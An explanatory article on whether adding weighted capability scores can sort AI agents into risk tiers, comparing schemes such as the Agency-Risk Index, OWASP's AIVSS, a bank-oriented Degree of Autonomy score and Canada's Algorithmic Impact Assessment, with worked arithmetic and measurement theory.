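# Can additive capability scores sort AI agents into risk tiers?

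## What does it mean to score an AI agent and place it in a risk tier?

An additive capability score is a single number that sums up how much an AI agent can do. An assessor rates the agent on several properties, such as its autonomy, the tools it can reach and how long it keeps information in memory, and then adds up the ratings, sometimes weighting some more heavily than others. Several governance schemes use these totals to sort agents into risk tiers, which are ordered categories that determine the controls an agent must have. An agent in the lowest tier may need little more than an activity log, while one in the highest may need an outside review before anyone switches it on.

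The method is older than AI agents. Statisticians rank countries on competitiveness or innovation in much the same way, by combining several measures into one index called a composite indicator. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's research centre, explains the choices involved in building one, most of which also arise when scoring agents. It is less clear that adding scores works for measuring the risk of harm.

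### Capability, permission and risk

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that agents commonly plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* gives a similar description and adds that agents perceive their environment and use tools as needed. A tool here is any software through which the agent acts, for instance to search the web, edit a database or make a payment. For scoring, it is enough to define an AI agent as an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools.

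IMDA describes such an agent as a language model combined with instructions, memory, planning, tools, and controls such as access limits and human approvals. Any of these parts can supply a factor, meaning one scored property of the agent, but factors differ in kind. Writing excellent emails is a capability, which a model has wherever it runs. Connecting the model to a company mailbox and letting it send messages is a permission, which the company grants and can withdraw. The risk, as distinct from both, is the chance that a confidential contract ends up with a competitor, together with the damage if it does.

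IMDA also splits what a deployment allows into action-space and autonomy. An agent's action-space is the range of actions open to it, which depends on its tools and the permissions on them. Its autonomy is how far it can decide for itself how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely a human is involved. An agent can have a lot of one and very little of the other. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background without supervision. Another agent might have many tools but stop to ask its user for feedback. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from both the agent's capability and the environment it works in.

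European guidance makes a similar distinction. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, lists the ability to use tools as a model capability. It puts access to tools in a separate list, along with the level of human oversight. Another list covers propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, which measures of skill and access would not capture.

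The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines risk as the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. In an example from *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a regulator might accept an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject the same harms at 95% and 5%, respectively. The memo, from a group at Oxford, explains that thresholds are nonetheless usually based on capability tests because these are relatively simple to run and avoid the uncertainty of estimating likelihood and severity. However, the tests leave out the people who might misuse the system and the setting in which it runs.

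A total built from autonomy, tool access and memory is therefore a proxy for risk, since it includes neither a probability nor a loss. Using a proxy may be reasonable, as doctors and insurers often do, but someone has to show that agents with higher totals pose more risk.

### Why organisations want one number

The main attraction of scoring agents is that it gives an organisation a routine way to match controls to risk. Controls cost money and get in the way of useful work, so nobody wants to put every meeting scheduler through the review that a trading agent needs. *Risk levels*, a summary of the AI Act by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states the same principle that riskier applications should face stricter rules. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), for example, attaches standard, enhanced and rigorous controls to three tiers.

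Tiers also bind people in advance. Caputo and colleagues define them as categories based on expected harm that specify beforehand which responses will follow. An organisation that has already written down what happens in the third tier will find it harder to talk itself out of those controls when a popular product lands there. (Harder, not impossible: it can still argue about the inputs.)

Scores also make agents easier to compare. A firm with two hundred agents cannot usefully read two hundred narrative risk assessments side by side, and a regulator looking across firms has even more to compare. Caputo and colleagues complain that developers of advanced AI have taken divergent and sometimes incompatible approaches, which makes the overall level of risk hard to see. They expect standard practices to help auditors and regulators as well as the companies' own risk managers. A published formula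 helps auditors because anyone with the recorded factor scores can redo the sum and check that the agent is in the right tier.

Builders of country indices give similar reasons. In *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) expect a single index to help with tracking progress, comparing countries and communicating briefly, but they say a sound one is hard to build. The OECD describes a long-running dispute over whether to combine indicators into one number. One camp thinks the combined number captures something real and gets policy makers' attention. The other would stop at a good set of separate indicators, mainly because it finds the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

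The OECD does not try to settle the dispute. It warns that a composite can hide serious failings in some dimensions if its construction is not transparent, and it regards composite indicators as a way to start a discussion. A tiering scheme instead uses the total to decide which controls apply to an agent, and that decision stands at least until someone reassesses the agent. An error that would move a country down a few places in a league table could leave an agent without a safeguard it needs.

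### Five steps from factors to a tier

The OECD's checklist for a composite indicator has ten steps, including filling in missing data and testing how much the builder's choices affect the result. For an agent score, five steps produce the tier.

**Choosing factors.** The OECD says index builders should first define clearly what they want to measure, then choose measures because they fit that definition, not because the data are available. It also criticises indices that mix inputs with outputs, such as an innovation index that combines research spending with the number of new products. Agent scores are prone to a similar confusion, because one list of factors can mix model skill, granted access and possible damage.

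Raw measures come in different units, so the builder has to rescale them to a common scale. One standard method, min-max, subtracts the lowest value in the group from each agent's value and divides by the range. Suppose a company's agents have between 2 and 22 tools. An agent with 12 tools then scores (12 − 2)/(22 − 2) = 0.5. If the company adds an agent with 102 tools, the 12-tool agent's score drops to (12 − 2)/(102 − 2) = 0.1, although nothing about that agent has changed. A categorical scale avoids this because the assessor matches each agent to a written description, such as "read-only access" or "can edit records", and gives it that description's number. This loses some detail, since two rather different agents can fit the same description.

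The simplest choice is to weight every factor equally. The OECD points out that equal weights are still weights, and that they can hide a lack of evidence for choosing others. Equal weighting can also count the same thing twice. If a scheme scores "tool access" and "number of connected systems" separately, and the two nearly always rise together, connectivity in effect gets double weight. Statistical methods and expert panels can supply other weights, but the OECD regards weights from any method as value judgements.

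**Combining.** da Silva Vieira and colleagues identify the arithmetic mean, weighted or unweighted, as the most common practice. In symbols, the additive score is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the agent's rescaled score on factor $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that factor, and the weights add up to 1. The weights here work as exchange rates. If factor A has twice the weight of factor B, one point less on A cancels two points more on B, and the total stays where it was.

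Three terms describe what a sum permits or leaves out:

- *Compensation* is the offsetting of a high score on one factor by low scores on others; in the OECD's example, the profiles 21, 1, 1, 1 and 6, 6, 6, 6 have the same average.
- *Interaction* means that the risk added by one factor depends on the level of another, much as certain air pollutants damage plants more in combination than the sum of their separate effects would suggest.
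- A *veto* is a condition that fixes or limits the tier whatever the other scores are, for example a rule that any agent able to move money without approval goes into the top tier.

**Setting cut-offs.** A cut-off is the score at which an agent moves from one tier to the next. Sorting agents into tiers requires cut-offs, but ranking countries does not, and the OECD's checklist has no step for setting them. Caputo and colleagues argue that the number of tiers and the position of the cut-offs should depend on how much risk society will tolerate, and that who sets these levels is a political question. They also recommend safety buffers, or margins for measurement error, so that a borderline system is not placed in a lower tier by mistake. The buffers should be wider where measurement is poor and in the higher tiers, where a mistake does more harm.

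### Three invented agents

A small invented scheme makes the arithmetic concrete. It has six factors, each scored from 0 (the agent lacks the property) to 3 (the agent has it in full):

- **Private-data access:** how much confidential material the agent can read.
- **Exposure to untrusted content:** how much the agent reads that outsiders could have written.
- **Outbound channel:** how freely the agent can send information out.
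- **Planning:** how far the agent works out its own sequence of steps.
- **Memory:** how much the agent keeps from one session to the next.
- **Learning:** how far the agent changes its behaviour in response to experience.

The first three depend mostly on what the deployment allows, and the other three are closer to what people usually mean by an advanced agent.

The assessor adds the six scores and divides by 18, the highest possible total. This is the same as dividing each score by 3, to put it on a scale from 0 to 1, and giving each factor a weight of one sixth in the additive formula. Cut-offs at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 separate the four tiers, and a score equal to a cut-off stays in the lower tier. Tier 1 therefore covers totals from 0 to 4, tier 2 from 5 to 9, tier 3 from 10 to 13, and tier 4 from 14 to 18.

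Mail agent X handles a manager's inbox. It reads confidential messages and mail from strangers, and it can write to anyone. It follows a fixed routine of fetching, summarising and replying, and it keeps nothing between sessions. Planner Y works in a sandbox, a closed computing environment from which it can send nothing out. It has no private data and sees only a little outside material, but it makes long plans, remembers earlier runs and adapts to them. Agent Z is the same as X except that it can't send messages. It reads and summarises the same mail, and the manager has to send any reply.

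| Factor | Mail agent X | Sandboxed planner Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private-data access | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Exposure to untrusted content | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Outbound channel | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Memory | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Learning | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| **Score (total ÷ 18)** | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| **Tier** | 2 (second-lowest) | 3 | 2 (second-lowest) |

X scores 9/18, which is exactly 0.50, so the rule for ties keeps it in tier 2. Y scores 10/18, or about 0.56, which puts it in tier 3. Y, the planner that can't send anything out, therefore gets stricter controls than X, which can mail confidential documents to a stranger. Z is X without the outbound channel, which lowers the total by three points. Its score is 6/18, or about 0.33, so it is also in tier 2 and has the same required controls as X.

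## Which schemes score AI agents, and how do they compute a tier?

Four published schemes differ in what they rate and how they calculate a score. The Agency-Risk Index and the Degree of Autonomy score rate the agent itself. AIVSS, from the software-security community OWASP, rates a security flaw in the context of a particular agent, and Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment rates a government project that automates decisions. All four add up points at some stage, but only the Agency-Risk Index uses plain averaging throughout.

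### An average of twelve ratings

The Agency-Risk Index (ARI) is part of a proposal for supervising agents while they run. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes six mechanisms, including logging what an agent plans and does, rechecking its permissions when its goals shift, and containing it when it breaks a rule. The index determines how much of this supervision an agent gets.

It has three dimensions. Autonomy is how far the agent carries out tasks of several steps independently, adaptability is how far it changes its behaviour in response to feedback, and continuity is how far it keeps its state from one session to the next. Each dimension has four criteria, which an assessor scores from 0 to 3. The formula averages within each dimension and then across the three:

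$$\text{ARI} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{P_{\text{autonomy}}}{12} + \frac{P_{\text{adaptability}}}{12} + \frac{P_{\text{continuity}}}{12}\right)$$

Each $P$ is the number of points the agent gets on the four criteria of that dimension. Four criteria can contribute at most 12 points, so dividing by 12 puts each dimension, and therefore the index, on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with an ARI of up to 0.25 has "basic agency". Up to 0.50 it is "semi-agentic", up to 0.75 "highly capable", and above that "fully agentic". The invented scheme that sorted mail agent X and planner Y has the same cut-offs and rule for ties.

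Since every dimension has four criteria, the ARI formula simplifies to the total number of points divided by 36, and the tier cut-offs fall at 9, 18 and 27 points. An agent with full marks for autonomy and none for anything else scores 12/36, or 0.33, which puts it in the second-lowest tier. An agent that keeps nothing between sessions can't reach the top tier, because full marks on the other two dimensions give only 24/36, or 0.67.

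Wang and colleagues argue for weighting the dimensions equally, "rather than individual criteria", because each dimension creates a different problem for whoever oversees the agent. But every dimension has the same number of criteria, four, so weighting the criteria equally would give the same result. Their argument also weakens the case for a single total. They say autonomy calls for controls on what the agent may do, adaptability for monitoring of its behaviour, and continuity for oversight of what it stores. Someone choosing between those controls needs to know which dimension is high, and can't work that out from the total.

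Agents in higher tiers get more of the six mechanisms and more frequent monitoring. The record of each action also includes the agent's tier, so that rules can refer to it. One example rule in *MI9* prevents tier 2 agents from running shell commands (direct instructions to the operating system) without approval.

The index is a research proposal. Most of its authors work in model risk management at Barclays, but they write that their views are not necessarily the bank's. As defined, all three dimensions describe how an agent works, not how much damage it could do.

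### Why OWASP stopped averaging

The Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the damage a vulnerability could cause. It gives each vulnerability, such as a poisoned software library or an access-control mistake, its own score, so a single agent can have a dozen scores.

The first input is a score from CVSS 4.0, the standard system for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions, such as how an attacker gets in, what access they need beforehand and what they could damage. As OWASP explains, experts have rated groups of similar answers, and the calculator looks up the group's score instead of adding up the answers. It then lowers that score if the flaw is milder than the worst case in the group.

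The second input is a sum of ten agent factors, each scored 0 if the agent lacks the property, 0.5 if it has it in a limited form and 1 if it has it in full. In the current version, 0.8, the factors are:

- autonomy, meaning action without human sign-off;
- the breadth and privilege of its tools;
- control through natural language;
- use of context from its surroundings;
- non-determinism, or how much its behaviour varies on the same input;
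- opacity, or how hard it is to trace why it acted;
- memory that persists across sessions;
- the ability to change identity or role while running;
- interaction with other agents;
- self-modification.

Version 0.5 had goal-driven planning in place of natural-language control. A written rubric defines the three levels. For tools, an agent scores 0 if it has read-only access, 0.5 if it has a tightly restricted mix of read and write access, and 1 if it has broad authority over something like a company's cloud systems.

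Version 0.5, a draft for comment from 2025, took the average of the two inputs. Writing $F$ for the factor sum and $T$ for a threat multiplier, the formula was

$$\text{AIVSS}_{0.5} = \frac{\text{CVSS} + F}{2}\times T$$

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and 0.97 (the default) if a working exploit exists. OWASP called the average simple and transparent, and chose equal weights because it considers the flaw and the agent around it equally important.

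OWASP replaced the average in version 0.8. The new formula starts from the CVSS score and adds an uplift, which fills part of the gap between that score and 10. A mitigation multiplier $M$ then scales the result:

$$\text{uplift} = (10 - \text{CVSS})\times\frac{F}{10}\times T$$

$$\text{AIVSS}_{0.8} = (\text{CVSS} + \text{uplift})\times M$$

$M$ is 1 where mitigations are weak or absent, 0.83 where they are partial and 0.67 where they are strong. The threat multiplier now affects only the uplift and drops to 0.5 for a flaw with no known exploit.

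Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score with the factor sum $F$, which pulled down the score of any flaw whose factor sum was lower than its CVSS score. Suppose a flaw that lets an attacker take over a system has a CVSS score of 9.4, and the system has none of the ten agent properties, so $F$ is 0. Let $T$ be 0.97 and $M$ be 1. OWASP doesn't work through this case, but version 0.5 gives (9.4 + 0)/2 × 0.97, which rounds to 4.6, or Medium. Version 0.8 instead adds an uplift to the CVSS score. The uplift here is zero, so the result is 9.4, or Critical. In version 0.8, only mitigations can bring the result below the CVSS score.

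One of OWASP's own examples is a realistic case of this. An attacker plants malicious code in a popular open-source library, and the code takes over the host machine when the agent starts up. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.3. In version 0.5, OWASP gave the flaw a factor sum of only 1.0 because the agent is merely the victim, which brought the final score down to 5.0, or Medium. OWASP wrote at the time that the low factor sum "correctly moderates the very high CVSS score". In version 0.8, the same flaw scores 9.7, or Critical.

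Part of that jump comes from OWASP raising the factor sum for this example from 1.0 to 6.5. For instance, it now gives the agent full marks for autonomy because the library runs its code at startup with no human review. Putting each factor sum into each formula separates the effect of the new scores from the effect of the new formula. The figures on the diagonal, 5.0 and 9.7, are OWASP's, and the other two follow from its formulas with the same inputs.

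| | Factor sum 1.0 | Factor sum 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 0.5 formula** | 5.0 (Medium) | 7.7 (High) |
| **Version 0.8 formula** | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.7 (Critical) |

The new formula is enough by itself to make the flaw Critical, whereas the new factor scores alone would have made it High.

The uplift can be very large when a flaw's CVSS score is low. In another of OWASP's examples, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 lets an attacker gradually steer a long-running assistant away from its goal. Version 0.5 scores this flaw 3.0, or Low, and version 0.8 scores it 7.1, or High. Under the old formula, one more factor point added about 0.49 to the score of any flaw. Under the new one, with $T$ at 0.97, it adds 0.77 to the score of this flaw and 0.06 to that of a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4. The agent's effect on the score therefore now depends on the flaw's CVSS score. The ten factors still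 contribute independently of one another, because the formula simply adds them, counting a point for opacity as much as a point for autonomy.

Scores have gone up in all ten of OWASP's worked examples. Version 0.5 rated four High, five Medium and one Low, while version 0.8 rates seven Critical and three High. The formula is only part of the cause, because the average factor sum in the examples also rose, from 5.55 to 7.65.

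Version 0.8 can still lower a severe flaw's score, but only through mitigations. Because $M$ multiplies the whole score, a flaw with strong mitigations ($M = 0.67$) can't score above 6.7, which is Medium, even if its CVSS score is 10. OWASP tries to limit this by setting $M$ to 1 by default and requiring evidence that a strong mitigation works under real operating conditions. It describes 0.67 as provisional, to be adjusted when organisations report how well their mitigations have worked.

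OWASP's severity bands, taken from CVSS, apply to individual flaws rather than the whole agent: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. To classify the agent as High, Moderate or Low, OWASP recommends a committee of security, privacy and engineering staff that uses the AIVSS scores and its own judgement. The classification determines how much testing the agent needs before release and who has to approve it. OWASP gives no formula for turning flaw scores into a classification, and it tells users not to average the scores.

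Version 0.8 of AIVSS, which appears to be the latest, was released on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). However, version 0.5's averaging formula is still in use. *Beyond the Mandate* (August 2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, scores 48 threats with that formula and an added mitigation factor. One threat with a CVSS score of 8.9, the top of the High band, scores 6.3. Under version 0.8, it would score at least 8.9 unless mitigations lowered it.

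### Tool-count inflation

Banks keep inventories of their statistical models and give each model a tier according to how much depends on it. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, adapt this practice to agents with their Degree of Autonomy score. Unlike the ARI, this score includes an explicit rating for harm.

That rating, impact ($I$), runs from 1 to 10 and reflects the worst financial or operational harm a wrong or manipulated output could cause. An agent that only looks up information gets 1. One that makes recommendations to a human with the authority to act on them gets 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without confirmation gets 10. The business owner assigns the rating, and the chief risk officer or a delegate must countersign it. Autonomy ($A$) runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions.

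Each tool on the agent's declared list adds 0.5 points if it only reads internal data, 1 if it only reads an external source, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if its effects are irreversible, as with a wire transfer.

Narayanan and Nagaraj reject the obvious formula, which multiplies impact by autonomy and adds the tool points. The tool points have no upper limit, so a long list of harmless tools produces a high score, a problem called tool-count inflation. Their example is AG-17, one of 17 agents in a simulated bank inventory. It indexes logs and documents and can't change anything. Its impact is 2 and its autonomy is 1, but its 60 read-only tools add 30 points, which brings the total to 32.

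They don't compare that 32 with plain sums for the other agents, but their published inputs allow it. By plain sum, AG-17 would rank above three of the six agents they place in the middle tier, including the one that values collateral and the one that flags breaches of trading limits. Giving harmless tools low weights doesn't prevent this, because the weights of enough such tools still add up to a high score.

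Their remedy is to cap the tool points at 20 and to weight the two parts:

$$R = 0.6\,(I \times A) + 0.4\,\min\left(\sum_{s} w_s n_s,\ 20\right)$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of tools in class $s$ and $w_s$ is the points for each. The highest possible score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38. Tier 1, the strictest, begins at 75% of that, or 28.5, and tier 2 begins at 40%, or 15.2. Any lower score is tier 3.

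| Agent | $I \times A$ | Tool points before the cap | Plain sum | Revised score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-01, trade execution | 50 | 13 | 63 | 35.2 | 1 |
| AG-10, limit-breach alerts | 21 | 9.5 | 30.5 | 16.4 | 2 |
| AG-08, collateral valuation | 21 | 8 | 29 | 15.8 | 2 |
| AG-17, log and document indexer | 2 | 30 | 32 | 9.2 | 3 |

The revision works for AG-17, which drops to the bottom of this table. But Narayanan and Nagaraj claim more for it than they prove. They write in their abstract that the number of tools alone "can never lift an agent's tier". They show only that the tool term contributes at most 8 points, too few to get an agent out of tier 3 if the rest of its score is close to zero. Tools can still lift an agent with a middling score into a higher-risk tier. For example, an agent with an impact of 7, an autonomy of 3 and no tools scores 12.6, which is tier 3. With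 twenty tools that only read internal data, it scores 12.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 16.6, which is tier 2.

This also happens in their own inventory. Without the tool term, seven of the 17 agents would be one tier lower, including two of the four in tier 1. The higher tier may well be right for agents whose tools can do real damage, and it would be odd to include tools in the score if they never affected the tier. But the cap only limits inflation, and it doesn't stop a developer from lowering the score by registering six functions as one tool.

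The tier determines how much testing an agent must pass. Tier 1 agents face simulated attacks, tests of the limits on every tool setting, and a review of at least 500 samples of their reasoning, while tier 3 agents need only a check on the distribution of their outputs. The score, published in July 2026, is a research proposal like the ARI. Narayanan and Nagaraj say they chose the cap of 20 for their simulation and that a real bank would have to calibrate it against operational data.

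### A points system already in force

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is the oldest of the four schemes and the only compulsory one. According to *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, the assessment is mandatory and supports the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making. It covers all automated decision systems, so a simple program that sorts benefit claims needs an assessment just as much as an AI agent doing the same job.

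The assessment is a questionnaire with, by the OECD's count, 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The risk questions cover areas such as the system's design, the type of decision, its impact and the data. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes audit trails and a way for people to contest a decision. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains that the points for each question depend on how much risk it introduces or mitigates. The risk points add up to a raw impact score, and the mitigation points to a separate mitigation score.

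Under the rules as they stood in 2024, a project's raw impact score is reduced by 15% if its mitigation score reaches 80% of the maximum, and is otherwise left unchanged. The result, as a share of the highest possible impact score, determines the level: level I up to 25%, level II up to 50%, level III up to 75% and level IV above that.

A department that has earned 79% of the mitigation points gets no deduction, but one or two more good answers would earn it the full amount. The deduction is never more than 15 percentage points, and each level is about 25 points wide, so safeguards can lower a project by one level at most. In AIVSS version 0.8, by comparison, strong mitigations can lower a flaw from Critical to Medium.

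The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps staff prioritise claims list a raw impact score of 30, a mitigation score of 29 and a final score of 30, so the safeguards did not lower the score. Even without a deduction, the project is at level I, where the department doesn't need peer review or have to notify the public.

The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that Canada has revised the scoring algorithm for its assessment, which the team in charge calls a work in progress.

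### Scores for the parts of an agent

Newer schemes apply the same arithmetic to the components that developers attach to agents. *SkillVetBench* (2026) scores skills, which are add-on packages that teach an agent a particular task. It rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five dimensions:

- how easily someone could steer it off-task;
- how sensitive its data is;
- whether its effects are reversible;
- how far harm would spread;
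- how much it adds to the power of other skills.

Data sensitivity and reversibility have a weight of 1.5, and the rest have a weight of 2. The lower weight reduces double counting, because those two often rise and fall with the CVSS measures of impact. A skill for controlling Windows computers gets 21.5 of the 27 available points, or 8.0 on a scale of 10.

*MCPThreatHive* (2026) scores threats to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It adds four weighted factors and raises the total by 10% to 20% for each of several features specific to agents, such as an attack that chains tools together. The score can't exceed 10. Users can change the weights or replace the formula to suit their risk tolerance, so the same score may represent very different risks at two organisations.

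Even without such adjustments, a score or tier from one scheme doesn't mean the same thing in another. Tier 1 is the strictest tier in the Degree of Autonomy score, while level I is the mildest in Canada's assessment. An AIVSS score of 7 applies to a single flaw, and an agent with that flaw might have almost any ARI.

| Scheme | What it scores | Factors | Calculation | Categories and cut-offs | Status |
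|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' Agency-Risk Index | An agent | Twelve criteria (0 to 3) in three dimensions | Total points ÷ 36 | Four tiers, cut at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 | Research proposal, 2025 |
| OWASP's AIVSS 0.5 | A flaw in an agent | CVSS score and ten agent factors (0, 0.5 or 1) | (CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier | Severity bands in the style of CVSS | Draft of 2025, since replaced but still in use |
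| OWASP's AIVSS 0.8 | A flaw in an agent | CVSS score and ten agent factors (0, 0.5 or 1) | (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation multiplier | Bands cut at 4.0, 7.0 and 9.0; a committee classifies the agent | Released March 2026 |
| Narayanan and Nagaraj's Degree of Autonomy score | An agent | Impact (1 to 10), autonomy (1 to 5), tool points (at most 20) | 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × tool points | Three tiers, cut at 15.2 and 28.5; tier 1 is the strictest | Research proposal, July 2026 |
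| Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A project that automates decisions | Weighted questions on risk and mitigation | Risk points, less 15% if mitigation reaches 80% of its maximum (2024 rules) | Four levels, cut at 25%, 50% and 75% of the maximum (2024 rules) | Mandatory under a federal directive |

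## When is it legitimate to add the scores?

Adding the scores ranks agents by risk only under two conditions. Equal steps on a scale have to add equal risk, so that going from 0 to 1 adds as much as going from 2 to 3. The trade-off between any two factors also has to stay the same whatever the agent scores on the other factors.

### Order and distance

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how much we can infer from their numbers. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a harder mineral gets a higher number but the gap between 3 and 4 need not equal the gap between 8 and 9. An interval scale has equal gaps, as in Celsius, where warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as warming from 20 to 30.

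The two kinds of scale differ in which changes to their numbers are allowed. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the unit and the zero point but keeps equal gaps equal. On an ordinal scale, any new numbers in the same order work as well as the old ones. Stevens's rule, which *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates, is to use only statistics that remain valid under every allowed change. A median remains valid under any change that keeps the order, because the same item stays in the middle, but a sum may not.

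Suppose a scheme has two factors, each scored from 0 to 3. One agent scores 3 and 0, and another scores 2 and 2, so their totals are 3 and 4. If the scale is only ordinal, the numbers show only the order of the levels, and the top level could equally be labelled 5. The totals would then be 5 and 4, which reverses the ranking even though neither the agents nor the assessors' judgements have changed.

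Relabelling can also make mail agent X and sandboxed planner Y swap tiers. If the top level of private-data access is worth 5 points instead of 3 and nothing else changes, the highest possible total rises from 18 to 20. X then scores 11/20, or 0.55, which puts it in tier 3, and Y scores 10/20, or exactly 0.50, which puts it in tier 2. The written descriptions of the levels give no reason to prefer 3 points to 5.

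### OWASP's warning about its own scores

OWASP warns that AIVSS 0.8 scores "are not interval data", which means the step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same difference in real-world impact as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. It therefore advises against averaging scores and tells users to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical.

But every AIVSS score includes an average of ordinal ratings, the factor sum divided by ten. OWASP's rubric puts the three levels of each factor in a sensible order but doesn't show that they are evenly spaced. On the tools factor, the step from restricted writing to broad authority looks much bigger than the step from read-only access to restricted writing, yet each adds half a point.

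Two of OWASP's worked examples have the same factor sum, 8.0. The first, in which an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session, has seven Full ratings and two Partial. The second, in which a message makes a chain of agents fail, has six Full and four Partial. If Partial were worth 0.3 instead of 0.5, the sums would be 7.6 and 7.2. If it were worth 0.7, they would be 8.4 and 8.8, so the order of the two examples depends on the number OWASP assigns to Partial.

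OWASP doesn't test how much this affects the final scores, but its published ratings are enough to calculate the effect. The table uses OWASP's threat multiplier of 0.97 and mitigation multiplier of 1, and changes only the value of Partial.

| Worked example | CVSS score | Full / Partial ratings | Partial = 0.3 | Partial = 0.5 (OWASP) | Partial = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained credentials | 8.7 | 7 / 2 | 9.7 (Critical) | 9.7 (Critical) | 9.8 (Critical) |
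| Chain of failing agents | 7.1 | 6 / 4 | 9.1 (Critical) | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.6 (Critical) |
| Poisoned memory | 5.8 | 6 / 3 | 8.6 (High) | 8.9 (High) | 9.1 (Critical) |
| Gradual change of goal | 2.1 | 6 / 1 | 6.9 (Medium) | 7.1 (High) | 7.2 (High) |

### Are rough numbers good enough?

Stevens saw no point in strictly enforcing his own rule. He wrote that most of the scales psychologists used successfully were ordinal, and that taking means of them, though strictly improper, often "leads to fruitful results". But he warned that the means are wrong to the extent that the gaps between scale values are unequal, so people should be careful about what they conclude from them. Some statisticians object to the rule itself. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that designers of statistical software were adopting Stevens's categories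 while ignoring old criticisms of them and decades of progress in data analysis.

OWASP's ten examples give the practical view some support. Setting Partial to any value between 0.3 and 0.7 leaves eight of them in the same severity band, and the two that change are the last two in the table. But some of that stability comes from the CVSS score, which stays the same when Partial's value changes. A plain sum such as Wang and colleagues' Agency-Risk Index has no such fixed component, because every point comes from a rating on a four-level scale.

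Assessors can also measure how big the gaps are. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot's introduction to measurement for decisions with several criteria, explains how to do this by trading one factor against another. In their example, a consultant is choosing an office. He would accept a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20 if the share of his clients living nearby rose from 70% to 78%. Starting from 78%, he would want 88% in return for the same five minutes. The two increases are therefore worth the same to him, although one is eight percentage points and the other is ten. Assessors could ask similar questions about agents, such as what increase in tool access would add as much risk as long-term memory does.

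The answers would probably not determine the numbers exactly, because with only three or four levels per factor, a step on one factor will rarely match a step on another exactly. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example that ranks all six combinations of a three-level factor and a two-level factor. Additive scores reproduce that ranking whether the middle level sits a third or two-thirds of the way from the bottom level to the top. So even if a panel of experts agreed on every comparison, a wide range of values for Partial might fit their answers.

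### Trade-offs that depend on something else

Evenly spaced levels would still not be enough to justify adding the scores. Bouyssou and Pirlot give the example of a meal with two attributes, main course and wine. Most gourmets want red with beef and white with fish, so nobody can give the wines points that hold for every meal.

The condition that rules this out is mutual preferential independence. Write $a \succsim b$ for "agent $a$ is at least as risky as agent $b$", and pick any group of factors $J$. Let $x_J$ and $y_J$ be two sets of scores on that group, and let $z$ and $z'$ be two sets of scores on all the remaining factors. The condition is that

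$$(x_J, z) \succsim (y_J, z) \implies (x_J, z') \succsim (y_J, z')$$

for every group $J$ and every choice of scores. In words, if two agents differ only on some factors, the scores they share on the rest have no bearing on which is riskier. The name comes from decision theory, where the ranking is usually one of preference, but the mathematics is the same for a ranking by risk.

The additive representation theorem connects this condition to sums. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* set out a version in 1960, and the OECD cites it along with later work by Keeney and Raiffa (1976). Suppose there are at least three factors that make a difference to risk. Then there are point values $v_i$ such that

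$$a \succsim b \iff \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(a_i) \geq \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(b_i)$$

if and only if the factors are mutually preferentially independent. Here $a_i$ is agent $a$'s level on factor $i$, and $v_i(a_i)$ is the number of points it gets for that level. The theorem assumes that the ranking covers every pair of agents and never goes round in a circle. It also assumes scales fine enough for a change on one factor to offset a change on another exactly, and no difference so large that repeated smaller steps could never add up to it. When all this holds, the points form interval scales with a common unit, so the gaps between them are meaningful too.

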